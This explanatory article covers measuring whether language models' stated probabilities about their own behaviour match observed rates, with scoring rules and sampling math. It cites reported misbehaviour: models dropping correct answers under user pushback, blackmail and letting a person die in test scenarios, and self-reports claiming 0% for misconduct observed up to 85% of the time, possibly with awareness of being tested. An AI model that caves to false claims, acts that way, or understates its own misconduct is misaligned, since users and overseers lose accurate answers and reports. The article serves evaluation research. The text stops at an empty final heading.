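# Eliciting calibrated probability estimates from language models about their own behaviour

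## What a calibrated self-estimate is

A language model's self-estimates are calibrated when the probabilities it states for its own behaviour match the frequencies that testers observe. Suppose a tester asks a model in how many of 100 conversations it would drop a correct answer when the user objects, and the model answers 0. The tester then runs 100 such conversations, and the model drops the correct answer in 30 of them. The model's *stated probability*, the number it gives when asked how likely or how frequent its own behaviour is, was 0%. Its *behaviour rate*, the share of runs in which the behaviour appears, was 30%, so the estimate was off by 30 percentage points.

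The figures are invented, but real ones are similar. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models reversed between 13% and 27.5% of their initially correct judgments when users asserted something false. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer under pushback in each of a range of exam subjects. Its estimate was 0% for every subject.

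### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With the *temperature* *T* included, as in *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), the probability of token *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

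The software then picks the next token by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and repeats the step. One unlikely draw early in a reply can change the rest of it, so the model may keep its answer in one run and give it up in another run of the same prompt.

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the more likely tokens. Suppose a single token decides whether the model abandons its answer, only two candidates matter, and at *T* = 1 they have probabilities of 30% (abandon) and 70% (keep). Changing the temperature raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. At *T* = 0.5 the odds of 3 to 7 become 9 to 49, and the model abandons its answer in about 16% of runs. At *T* = 2 it does so in about 40%. As *T* approaches zero the rate falls to 0%, because the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) avoid greedy decoding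 in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* because a model that abandons its answer in 20% of draws would show a rate of 0%. They instead sample each test question 20 times at temperature 0.7.

A model's output often varies between runs even at temperature zero, where in theory it should be the same every time (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on load, and batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these tiny differences have a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8, which is where a behaviour that could go either way tends to fall.

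Testers cannot always choose the temperature, either. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the setting. A post in the thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum quotes an error message that lists 1, the default, as the only supported value. For such models, testers can measure the rate only at the provider's settings.

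### A rate belongs to a situation

A model therefore has a rate of caving to users only for a particular prompt or set of prompts, under a particular system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) and particular sampling settings. Changing any of these can change the rate a lot.

The wording of an objection strongly affects how often a model changes its answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding*, "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, and an explicit false claim changed 15–34%. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven models 240 short moral cases, replayed each conversation with one added line from the user, and compared the result with a replay without that line. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control when the user voiced a fairly confident opposite opinion, and 4.7 points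 more often when the user mildly questioned the answer without proposing another. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13.1 points after the opinion and 21.7 points after the mild challenge, so which of the two models is more pliable depends on the wording. These moral verdicts have no answer key, so a change need not be a mistake.

Formatting instructions matter too. Benchmarks usually include one, such as "answer with the letter only", so that software can grade the replies. Gupta and colleagues moved that instruction from the user's objection into the original question, on the same 36 items, with slightly different wording. Caving rose by 19.0 points in one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and fell by 7.8 points in another, Qwen3-4B. Some tests depend on the system prompt. In MASK, an honesty benchmark that Blandfort and Pawar use, the system prompt presses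 the model to assert the opposite of what it affirms when asked neutrally, so the benchmark measures how often the model lies under that pressure. The model's role also matters. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared profiles of the same model when it made decisions in the first person, gave advice and carried out tasks. The profiles correlated at 0.76 on average, but at only 0.37 for some pairs.

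Averaging over prompts also hides how much the rate varies between them. An *item* is one exact test prompt, and a *condition* is a group of items summarised by a single rate. In a condition with a rate of 30%, each item could go wrong in 30% of runs, or 30% of the items could always go wrong and the rest never, with no randomness between runs. Huang and Zhang found a mixture of the two. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 25.5 points over all the moral cases, but by 91.7 points on the ten where its own verdicts had been close to evenly split before anyone objected.

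The question "How often do you give in to users?" has no correct answer until someone specifies the users, the subject and the settings. If a tester asks it without those details and compares the reply with one benchmark, the result depends both on how well the model predicts its own behaviour and on how closely the benchmark resembles whatever situation the question suggested.

### Four things to ask for

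Questions about a model's own future come in at least four kinds, and they need different evidence.

The narrowest self-estimate concerns the model's next answer to one prompt. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) show a model a prompt and ask about a property of the reply it would give, such as whether the next number in a sequence would be odd or even. They then run the prompt itself in a separate conversation and compare the reply with this *self-prediction*. At temperature 0, a single run is enough to check the prediction. At temperature 1, the reply can vary between runs, so they compare the prediction with the distribution of replies. A model can often be right without being able to predict its own replies to particular prompts. If it produces even numbers 80% of the time, always predicting "even" will be right 80% of the time, and Binder and colleagues count a model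 as failing if it does no better than that.

The estimate in the opening case is a rate over many situations. Blandfort and Pawar ask for it with the words "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you", followed by the action. In their test of caving, each condition is one subject from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and they measure the rate on 20 questions per subject. Researchers can check this kind of estimate too, by running the model enough times on a fair sample of the situations.

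A model can also estimate its chance of success at a task. *Position* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model states the probability that it will answer a question correctly before it answers, and the tester compares that number with its accuracy over repeated attempts. Running the model is no longer enough to check the estimate, because someone must also know the right answer. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in every run, and puts its chance of being correct at 95%, may predict its own words perfectly and still give a wrong estimate because it is mistaken about Australia. Blandfort and Pawar make the same point about the part of their study that scores exam accuracy, where self-prediction mixes knowledge of one's response with knowledge of the truth. The opening case involves both kinds of check, since the transcript shows that the model changed its answer, but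 only an answer key shows that the dropped answer was correct.

The chance of a harmful outcome in the world is furthest from anything a test run can settle. Suppose a model gives in when a user disputes a correct drug dose. The probability of injury is roughly a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{behaviour})$$

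The middle factor is a behaviour rate, which the tester can measure by running the model. How often such conversations arise depends on users. Whether the user then takes the wrong dose, and how it affects them, depends on the people involved, including pharmacists, and on the user's body. A model may estimate the whole product, but running the model even a million times would check only the middle factor.

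### Measuring the agreement

Calibration in the strict sense is a property of many answers taken together. A model is calibrated if the things it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, and the same holds at every other probability level.

Estimates of facts about the world show how this can fail. *Depth or Description?* (2026) compares percentages stated by four language models with known answers, including fifteen attributes of 101 animals. Across the four models, things given a probability of almost 0% were true 7% of the time. On the animal questions, the models answered exactly 0 or exactly 100 in 89–99% of cases. The average gap between stated and observed frequency across bins, a common summary of calibration, was only 0.089, so it barely reflected these problems. Log loss, which heavily penalises confident errors, was clearly worse for the stated percentages than for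 probabilities taken directly from the models' tokens.

A tester checking self-estimates usually has a list of conditions and, for each one, the rate at which the behaviour occurred and the probability the model stated. The table below uses five invented conditions. Its three models abandon correct answers at identical rates and differ only in the probabilities they state.

| Subject | Behaviour rate | Model A states | Model B states | Model C states |
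|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Geography | 20% | 5% | 30% | 0% |
| Chemistry | 30% | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| Law | 40% | 15% | 30% | 0% |
| Ethics | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| *Mean absolute error* | | 20 points | 12 points | 30 points |
| *Signed bias* | | −20 points | 0 | −30 points |
| *Brier score* | | 0.235 | 0.210 | 0.300 |
| *Correlation* | | +1 | undefined | undefined |

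*Mean absolute error* is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction. Model A is off by 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 points, an average of 20. *Signed bias* is the average of stated probability minus behaviour rate, so negative values mean understatement. Model A always understates, so its bias is −20. Model B's errors of +20, +10, 0, −10 and −20 cancel to a bias of zero, even though four of its five answers are wrong. A bias near zero is therefore little evidence of accuracy unless the absolute error is also reported.

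The *Brier score* works on single runs. Code a run as *o* = 1 if the behaviour appears and *o* = 0 if it doesn't, take the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and *o*, and average over all runs. For a condition with behaviour rate *y* the average works out as

$$y(1-p)^2 + (1-y)p^2 = (p-y)^2 + y(1-y)$$

The term (*p* − *y*)² is the squared miss, which is smallest when the model states the true rate. This makes the score a proper scoring rule, meaning that the honest probability does best on average, and *Position* calls for such a rule. The other term, *y*(1 − *y*), is the randomness of the runs, which no answer can remove. It averages 0.19 in the table, so a model that stated all five rates exactly would still score 0.19. Model B's score of 0.210 is fairly close to that minimum.

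*Correlation* (usually Pearson's *r*, from −1 to +1) measures whether the stated probabilities rise and fall in line with the rates. Model A scores +1 even though every probability it states is wrong. Model B has the smaller error, but its correlation is undefined because it gives the same answer for every subject. Model B is also perfectly calibrated in the strict sense, because it gives 30% for all five subjects and the behaviour appears in 30% of runs overall, yet its answers don't show which subject is riskiest. The ordering can even be backwards when the levels are nearly right. If the true rates are 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32% and the answers are 32, 31, 30, 29 and 28%, no answer is off by more than four points, but the correlation is −1.

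Which measure matters depends on the use. A tester with time to examine only two subjects needs the ordering, while a company deciding whether the model is fit to give legal advice needs the level. If the ordering is right, a tester with a few measured rates can often correct the levels. Doubling Model A's answers and adding ten points makes all five exact, but no such rescaling works for Model B. Blandfort and Pawar use correlation as their main score, count constant answers as zero correlation, and also report absolute error and signed bias. They ask their questions at temperature 0, while the behaviour has its own sampling settings. As they acknowledge, this mismatch can shift the levels but matters little for the ordering.

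The zeros from Model C, the model in the opening case, could be poor estimates of the average over runs or correct predictions of the most likely outcome in a single run. A *mean-type report* gives the average, so it is 30% for something the model does in 30% of runs. A *mode-type report* gives only the most likely outcome, so it is 0% in that case and 100% for something the model does in 70% of runs.

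### Why anyone asks

People usually ask a model about its behaviour, instead of running it to find out, because asking takes less work. A question about a rate takes one short prompt and returns one number. To measure how often a model breaks company policy as an airline's customer-service agent, Blandfort and Pawar had to run each task eight times, with up to 40 steps per run and a second model playing the customer. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, collected 4,644 task records to describe how 18 models go about everyday jobs, such as whether they ask the user questions first. They then asked the models how they typically behave. The answers matched the models' most common behaviour on roughly half of the 23 traits, too few for asking to replace measurement.

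Other situations are rare, and a behaviour that appears once in ten thousand runs will probably not appear in a thousand. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model's account of itself could be valuable in unusual hypothetical scenarios, where there may be no record of its behaviour to consult.

Some tests are also too dangerous to run for real, such as giving a model control of a live power grid to count how often it does damage. Testers build imitations instead, such as Anthropic's scenarios in which a model with access to a company's email can resort to blackmail or let a person die. The rate of misbehavior in an imitation may differ from the rate in the real situation. Several of the strongest models never misbehaved in these scenarios, but Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the strongest models had detected the test.

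Self-estimates would be most useful in situations where nobody can check them. Testers can compare stated probabilities with behaviour rates only where runs are inexpensive and safe, so they must argue that any agreement they find also holds in the situations they can't test.

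## How to tell an average from a most-likely-outcome report

If a model answers 0% for something it does in 30% of runs, it has either estimated the average badly or correctly reported the most likely outcome, and the number alone doesn't show which. A tester who mistakes a most-likely-outcome report for an average will conclude that the model knows nothing about its behaviour, and a company that makes the same mistake will plan as if there will be no failures. Statisticians have dealt with this ambiguity in human forecasts by starting from the penalty for being wrong, because the best answer depends on that penalty.

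### Which answer each penalty rewards

Suppose a forecaster has to give a single number *x* for an uncertain outcome *Y*. If the penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty is

$$E[(x-Y)^2] = (x-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

where *μ* is the mean of *Y* and Var(*Y*), the variance, measures how widely the outcomes scatter around it. As with the Brier score, which is the yes/no case, only the first term depends on the answer. It is zero when *x* = *μ*, so squared error rewards the mean.

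With absolute error, |*x* − *Y*|, raising *x* by a small amount increases the error by that amount if the outcome lies below *x* and reduces it by that amount if the outcome lies above. Raising *x* therefore lowers the expected error as long as the outcome is more likely to lie above *x* than below it. The best answer is the median, where the two chances are equal.

Right-or-wrong scoring gives a penalty of 1 to any answer *x* that differs from the outcome *Y*. The expected penalty is 1 − P(*Y* = *x*), so the best answer is the most probable value, the mode.

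Now take a behaviour that either appears in a run (1) or doesn't (0), with a rate of 0.3. The expected penalties for three possible answers are:

| Answer | Squared error | Absolute error | Right-or-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The 0.21 comes from 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3². Squared error favours the answer 0.3. Absolute error and right-or-wrong scoring both favour 0, because a yes/no outcome has the same median and mode unless its rate is exactly 50%. Under right-or-wrong scoring, 0.3 is the worst answer in the table because each run's outcome is either 0 or 1, so 0.3 is never right.

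The difference between the average and the most likely outcome matters most when the unlikely outcome is expensive. Suppose an agent that issues refunds loses nothing in 97% of runs and $100 in the other 3%. The mean loss is $3, while the median and the mode are both $0. Over 1,000 runs the company should expect to lose about $3,000, but a forecaster who reports the most likely loss for each run would predict a total of $0. Scoring by squared error favours the true average only slightly, with an expected penalty of 291 for answering $3 and 300 for answering $0. Scoring by absolute error favours $0, with an expected penalty of 3, compared with 5.82 for answering $3.

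A question's wording also affects which outcome the forecaster summarises. "Will you give in?" is about one run, and at a rate of 30% the most likely answer is no. "Out of 100 conversations, in how many will you give in?", the form Blandfort and Pawar use, is about a count. If the runs are independent, the count's mean, median and most likely value are all 30, so 0 is not a good answer under any of the three penalties for a model with an accurate estimate of its rate. A model that answers 0 anyway is either wrong about its behaviour or has answered the question about one run.

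The first exception is a rate below about 1%, where the most likely count in 100 runs is 0. Asking about 10,000 runs avoids this problem, since at a rate of 0.5% the most likely count is then 50. The second exception is a model that spreads its estimate over very different rates. If it assigns an 80% chance to never giving in and a 20% chance to giving in half the time, the expected count in 100 runs is 10, but the most likely count is 0.

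### When the outcome can take any value

Right-or-wrong scoring works when the outcome has a limited number of possible values. With a continuous quantity, such as a length of time, the chance of naming the exact value is zero, so every answer gets the same penalty.

Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) prove in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that no other penalty does better. Statisticians call a summary *elicitable* if some penalty makes it the best answer, on average, for every distribution under consideration. Heinrich showed in 2014 that the mode of a continuous quantity isn't elicitable, but his proof relied on odd distributions with a tall, thin peak containing almost none of the probability. The newer proof covers smooth distributions with a single peak, the kind applied work usually assumes.

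Two distributions can be almost flat over the same interval and differ only in where they have a slight peak, one at *x*₁ and the other at *x*₂. A penalty that rewards reporting the mode must be lower on average for *x*₁ under the first and for *x*₂ under the second. As the peaks shrink, both distributions approach the same flat one, so the average penalties for *x*₁ and *x*₂ over that interval must be equal. The same holds for other intervals, and combining them shows that the penalty must be the same for *x*₁ and *x*₂ at practically every outcome, so it can't reward reporting the true peak.

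Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) had already shown in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* that indirect methods, such as scoring other summaries and computing the mode from them, generally fail too.

A tester can approximate the mode by counting an answer as right whenever it falls within a fixed distance of the outcome. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) explains that the best answer is then the midpoint of the window that contains the most probability, among windows twice that distance wide. As the window narrows, its midpoint approaches the mode. A tester who wants a model's most likely loss in dollars can therefore ask for the most likely band, say $0 to $10, and score that. Yes/no behaviours don't need this workaround.

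### Forecasters who were never told which summary to give

Economists face this problem in surveys. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks people, "What do you believe your annual earnings will be in four months?" Someone who sees a 90% chance of still earning $50,000 and a 10% chance of moving to a job that pays $70,000 could reasonably answer $52,000 (the mean) or $50,000 (the median and the mode). Like most economic surveys, this one doesn't specify which to report.

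Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, developed a test that infers the summary from the forecasts and what later happened. It relies on the idea that a rational forecaster makes no errors that they could have predicted from what they already knew. What counts as an error depends on the summary, so the test has a separate check for each:

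- If people report means, their forecasts minus the outcomes should average zero.
- If they report medians, outcomes should fall above and below the forecasts equally often.
- If they report modes, outcomes a short distance above the forecast should be about as common as outcomes a short distance below it, as they would be around the top of a hill. Distant outcomes hardly count.

The mode check is new. The mode can't be elicited exactly, so Dimitriadis and colleagues use the window approximation and narrow the window as the sample grows.

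Errors can average zero and still be predictable, for example if high forecasts are too high and low forecasts are too low. The test therefore also multiplies each error by quantities the forecaster knew at the time, such as the forecast itself or current income, and requires those products to average zero.

People may also report something between the mean, the median and the mode. To allow for this, the test combines the checks for all three, using weights that add up to one. The possible combinations form a triangle with one of the three summaries at each corner, and the test tries a dense grid of points across it. Any point that the test doesn't reject is a summary that people may have been reporting. If the test rejects every point, the forecasts weren't rational under any of these readings.

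Testing each point separately works even when the data can't determine the best-fitting weights. When outcomes are spread symmetrically around a single peak, the mean, median and mode are the same number, so no amount of data can show which one a forecaster meant. An estimate of the weights would then be meaningless, but the point-by-point test would correctly keep every point in the triangle.

Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the test to 3,916 pairs of forecasts and outcomes from the New York Fed's survey between 2015 and 2018. When they assumed only that people knew their own forecasts, the test rejected the mean (p = 0.014) and the median (p below 0.001) but not the mode (p = 0.77). It also rejected all mixtures except those very close to the mode. On the whole, the answers fit people who report the income they think most likely and ignore the less likely alternatives.

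The results differed by income, however. For people in the lowest third of incomes, the forecasts were consistent only with the mode and points near it. For the middle and highest thirds, they were consistent with both the mean and the mode. Better-off people may have been reporting means, or they may have been reporting modes of income distributions so symmetrical that the two could not be told apart. Forecasts by lower-income people under 40 were inconsistent with every point of the triangle, so those respondents were making predictable mistakes whichever point they were reporting.

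The test gave a different result for the Greenbook forecasts, which Federal Reserve Board staff prepare for the Fed's interest-rate meetings. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested 192 quarterly forecasts of US economic growth. Using the first or second official growth figures, they ruled out every summary except the mean and points near it. Using the most recently revised figures, they could not rule out the median either. Fed staff typically view these forecasts as the most likely outcome, so forecasters can be mistaken about which summary they are giving. A model that explains that its 0% means "most likely not" could be wrong in the same way, so its explanation still needs to be tested.

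One weakness of the survey result is that the test is less able to reject the mode than the mean. Four times as much data halves the uncertainty in the check for the mean but cuts it by only about a third in the check for the mode. Failing to reject the mode is therefore weaker evidence than failing to reject the mean. The test can still reject the mode, as it did for the Greenbook forecasts with a sample about one-twentieth the size of the survey's. Independent evidence also suggests that people tend to report modes. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite an experiment by Kröger and Pierrot (2019) in which participants had to summarise their own probability distribution in one number, and they chose the mode most often.

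The result also depends on which summaries the researcher allows. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, analysed the Greenbook forecasts with a family of summaries that can lean high or low depending on circumstances. On their reading, the staff exaggerate when they expect an extreme quarter. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that, in any such test, data can distinguish two summaries only where the summaries differ.

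### The same test for a model

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that tests whether language models report averages or most likely outcomes when they describe themselves, though one may exist on a blog or forum. The following example uses invented rates.

A tester has an easier task than an economist because the tester can run the model hundreds of times, measure the rate and compare the model's answer with it. The economist sees only one July income for each respondent, never the distribution behind it. A yes/no outcome also simplifies the comparison. Its median and mode coincide, so the triangle with the mean, median and mode at its corners becomes a line between the mean and the mode.

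Suppose the tester has measured the rates of six behaviours, all between 10% and 90%. Four kinds of reporter, all free of random error, would answer as follows. A *single-draw report* behaves like the result of one simulated run, so it is always 0% or 100% and can change each time the question is asked.

| Behaviour rate | Mean-type | Mode-type | Single-draw | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 100% in 1 asking out of 10, otherwise 0% | 0% |
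| 30% | 30% | 0% | 100% in 3 askings out of 10, otherwise 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 45% | 0% | 100% in 9 askings out of 20, otherwise 0% | 0% |
| 55% | 55% | 100% | 100% in 11 askings out of 20, otherwise 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 70% | 100% | 100% in 7 askings out of 10, otherwise 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% in 9 askings out of 10, otherwise 0% | 0% |

The mode-type reporter is hard to identify from the usual measures of agreement. Its answers correlate at 0.83 with the rates and have a signed bias of zero. Only the mean absolute error, 28 points, shows that something is wrong, and a mean-type reporter that guesses badly could have the same error.

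With only the three rates below 50%, the mode-type reporter answers 0% every time, so its correlation is undefined. Blandfort and Pawar's scoring would count this as zero, even though every answer correctly gives the most likely outcome. A model that has accurate information about its behaviour can therefore score low because it reports that information in the wrong form. A forced choice between two situations avoids the problem, because such a model can pick the riskier one however it would summarise each. When Blandfort and Pawar asked for such choices, the average correlation with behaviour was still only 0.22, so mode-type reporting can't fully explain their models' weak results.

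To place a model on the line between the mean and the mode, the tester can fit

$$s = w\,y + (1-w)\,[\,y > 0.5\,]$$

where *s* is the stated probability, *y* is the behaviour rate, and the bracket equals 1 if the rate is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A mean-type reporter has *w* = 1 and a mode-type reporter has *w* = 0.

Behaviours with rates near 0 or 1 are almost useless for estimating *w*. For rates below a half the bracket is 0, so each answer gives its own estimate, *w* = *s*/*y*. If rounding puts the model's answer off by 5 points, the estimate of *w* shifts by 0.11 at a rate of 45% and by 2.5 at a rate of 2%. The second shift is more than twice the whole distance between a mean-type and a mode-type reporter. At a rate of exactly 0, both reporters answer 0% and every value of *w* fits equally well. The same problem occurs near 100%. In an ordinary least-squares fit to the six rates above,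 the 45% and 55% behaviours get 67% of the weight, the 30% and 70% behaviours get 30%, and the 10% and 90% behaviours get 3%.

Rates very close to 50% also cause a problem, because the measured rate may fall on the wrong side of 50%. With 20 runs of a behaviour whose true rate is 45%, the measured rate will exceed 50% about a quarter of the time. The formula will then predict that a mode-type reporter answers 100%, when the reporter correctly answers 0%. At a true rate of 30%, this happens in fewer than 2% of cases. Behaviours with rates around 30% or 70% are therefore the most practical choice when the number of runs is limited.

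The fit can also give a badly wrong result for a model that fits neither description. If a model answers 0% to all six questions, the best value of *w* is 1.4, and software that restricts *w* to the range from 0 to 1 will report 1, a perfect mean-type reporter. With only the rates below 50%, the same model gets *w* = 0 and passes for a perfect mode-type reporter. Letting the two coefficients vary separately solves this:

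$$s = a\,y + b\,[\,y > 0.5\,]$$

A model that reports the mean has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a model that reports the most likely outcome has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and a model that always answers zero has 0 for both.

An intermediate value of *w* is harder to interpret. For a behaviour with a rate of 30%, *w* is 0.5 if the model states 15% every time, but also if it states 30% half the time and 0% the other half. These two cases can be distinguished by looking at the individual answers. A third possibility is that the model exaggerates how far the rate is from 50%, without jumping from 0% to 100% at that point. For example, when a single token decides the behaviour, a model that acts at temperature 1 but describes how it would act at temperature 0.5 will state about 16% for a rate of 30%, which is close to the 15% given by an even blend of mean and mode. The difference is clearer at rates nearer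 50%. At a rate of 45%, this model would state 40%, while the even blend would give about 23%.

Repeated asking is also the only way to recognise single-draw reports. Their average over many askings equals the behaviour rate, so it looks exactly like the average of mean-type reports. At temperature zero, single-draw reports can look exactly like mode-type reports, because the software always picks the more likely of the two answers.

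Temperature zero can also hide a mean-type report. Suppose a model has a 40% probability of answering "0" and a 20% probability each of answering "20", "30" and "40". At temperature zero it always answers 0, although its sampled answers would average 18. Blandfort and Pawar's models answered at temperature zero, so a constant 0% in their data could come from any of these sources.

### Zeros about misconduct

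A model may also answer 0% because it is stating how it thinks it should behave. If a tester asks how often it would leak confidential documents and it replies "I would not", that is a *policy answer*, which doesn't depend on how often the model actually leaks them. If the model leaks documents in 10% of runs, a most-likely-outcome report and a policy answer are both 0%. More runs won't distinguish the two, and neither will testing more misbehaviours with rates below 50%, because both answers will be 0% for all of them.

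They disagree when a model does something harmful in most runs. They can also disagree about harmless behaviours, such as opening a reply with a list, because there the model has no rule to recite. The tester therefore needs behaviours of both kinds on both sides of 50%:

| | Rate of 30% | Rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | Mean-type 30%, mode-type 0%, policy answer 0% | Mean-type 70%, mode-type 100%, policy answer 0% |
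| Neutral behaviour | Mean-type 30%, mode-type 0%, no policy to state | Mean-type 70%, mode-type 100%, no policy to state |

If a model answers 0% for a harmful behaviour that it shows 70% of the time, it isn't accurately reporting the most likely outcome. It could still be making an honest mistake, because it may not know that it behaves this way. If it correctly answers 0% for uncommon neutral behaviours and 100% for common ones, it can tell which of its habits are common, and zeros for all the harmful behaviours then look like a policy of answering zero for them. If it also answers 0% for neutral behaviours with a rate of 70%, it may answer zero to everything or know little about itself in general.

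Behaviours that a model considers good provide a further check, because the policy answer for them is high. Suppose a model thinks it should ask a clarifying question before starting a vague task but does so in only 30% of runs. A policy answer would be close to 100%, a mean-type report 30% and a mode-type report 0%, so all three can be told apart.

The tester has to sort the behaviours by what the model regards as harmful, which can differ from the tester's own view. Asking the model separately whether each action would be wrong can settle this. The harmful and neutral behaviours should also be about equally easy to predict. If the harmful ones arise only after 40 steps of tool use and the neutral ones appear in the first line of a reply, a difference in the answers may reflect how hard the behaviours are to predict rather than the model's policy.

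Nobody seems to have used this design, but some existing results are relevant because an accurate mode-type report can never be more than 50 points from the behaviour rate. In PropensityBench, a test of whether models under pressure use a forbidden tool, Blandfort and Pawar found that self-reports were on average 42 points below the measured rates. Accurate mode-type reports could produce that average only if most of the rates were just below 50%, which would be unlikely.

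Anthropic's scenarios of blackmail, leaking and letting a person die give a stronger hint, because the models' predictions look more like ignorance or a policy of not admitting misconduct than like reports of the most likely outcome. Measured rates reached 85% in the lethal scenario, yet the models Blandfort and Pawar tested almost always predicted 0% across the whole set, even when shown the full text. A model that knew its own behaviour and reported the most likely outcome would answer 100% for a condition with a rate of 85%. These summary figures don't pair each prediction with the rate for the same model and condition, but Blandfort and Pawar have released both sets of numbers, so anyone can make the comparison.

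### Averages over many situations

Companies usually want one figure for all of a model's work, so they may ask about many situations and average the answers. The resulting figure is right if the answers are mean-type reports, but it can be too high or too low if they are mode-type reports.

For example, a model might face 100 equally common situations, never misbehaving in 90 of them and misbehaving in 60% of runs in the other 10. Its true average rate is 6%. If it reports the most likely outcome for each situation, it answers 0% for the 90 and 100% for the 10, which averages 10%. If the rate in the 10 situations were 40% instead, the true average would be 4%, but the model would answer 0% for all 100 situations, so its reported average would be 0%.

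| Rate in the 10 difficult situations | True average | Average of mode-type reports |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 10% |
| 40% | 4% | 0% |

A company that compares two versions of a model this way could conclude that an update had eliminated a problem when it had removed only a third of it. The company could just as easily mistake a small increase for a large one. If an update raises the rate from 45% to 55% in the difficult situations, the reported average rises from 0% to 10%, although the true average rises by only one percentage point.

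Most-likely-outcome reports average to the correct rate when the model always responds the same way to a given prompt. If it always gives in on 30 of 100 prompts and never on the other 70, the most likely outcome for each prompt is the only outcome, and the reports average exactly 30%. The size of the error therefore depends on how much behaviour varies between runs of the same prompt.

Averaging can also hide which kind of report a model gives. In one version of their test, Blandfort and Pawar show the model the exact items, ask for a rate on each one and score the predictions after grouping the items into conditions. A condition's prediction could then be 30% because the model answered 30% for each of ten items, or because it answered 100% for three and 0% for the other seven.

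## How behaviour and reports are sampled

A tester estimates the rate of a behaviour from a limited number of runs, and the model may state a different probability each time the tester asks. A gap between the estimated rate and the stated probability can therefore come from poor self-prediction or from too few samples of the behaviour or the reports.

### How many runs a rate needs

If the runs are independent, the typical random error in a measured rate, its standard error, is

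$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{y(1-y)}{n}}$$

where *y* is the true rate and *n* is the number of runs. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true rate. For a behaviour with a rate of 30%:

| Runs | Standard error | Where 95% of measurements fall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 10–50% |
| 100 | 0.046 | 21–39% |
| 400 | 0.023 | 25–35% |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 28–32% |

Halving the sampling error in a behaviour's measured frequency takes four times as many runs. Twenty runs are usually enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs 10% of the time from one that occurs 60% of the time, but not enough to tell whether 20% or 35% was the better estimate.

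Finding out what a model usually does takes fewer runs than measuring how often it does it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined how consistently models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refuse requests on safety grounds. A single run agreed with the result of several runs 92.5% of the time, and the paper recommends at least three runs per prompt. Three runs can only produce rates of 0, 33, 67 or 100%, which is too coarse for checking calibration.

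The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of showing the behaviour. Items within a condition usually differ, so the tester also has to decide how to divide the runs among them. With *k* items and *m* runs of each, the variance of the measured rate (the square of its standard error) is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{k} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{km}$$

where *p* is the rate for a single item and the bar means an average over items. Running the same items again reduces only the second term. Suppose 30% of the questions in a subject always make the model give in and the others never do. Running 4 questions five times each gives a standard error of 23 points, while running 20 questions once each gives 10 points. More questions are therefore a better use of the budget, unless the tester cares only about those exact questions or wants to know how much replies vary between runs.

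Some tests also exclude runs, which makes their estimates less precise. Blandfort and Pawar's test of caving counts a question only if the model first answers it correctly. If the model gets 14 of a subject's 20 questions right, the standard error at a caving rate of 30% rises from 10 to 12 percentage points.

### Deciding whether the behaviour occurred

Software can detect some behaviours directly. In the airline test, Blandfort and Pawar count a violation whenever the model uses a tool to make a consequential change that the policy forbids. For open-ended replies, they use a fixed grader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to decide whether the model took the action. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano grades Gemini's replies so that no model grades itself.

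Grading errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. If a grader caught every real case but also flagged 2% of harmless replies, it would turn a true rate of 30% into 31.4%, but a true rate of 1% into about 3%. A model that correctly stated 1% would appear to understate its behaviour by a factor of three. To correct for this, the tester can read a random sample of flagged replies and another of unflagged ones, and count the mistakes in each.

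The judge's verdicts can also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge at its default temperature of 1, so it could label the same reply differently on different runs.

### Noise ceilings

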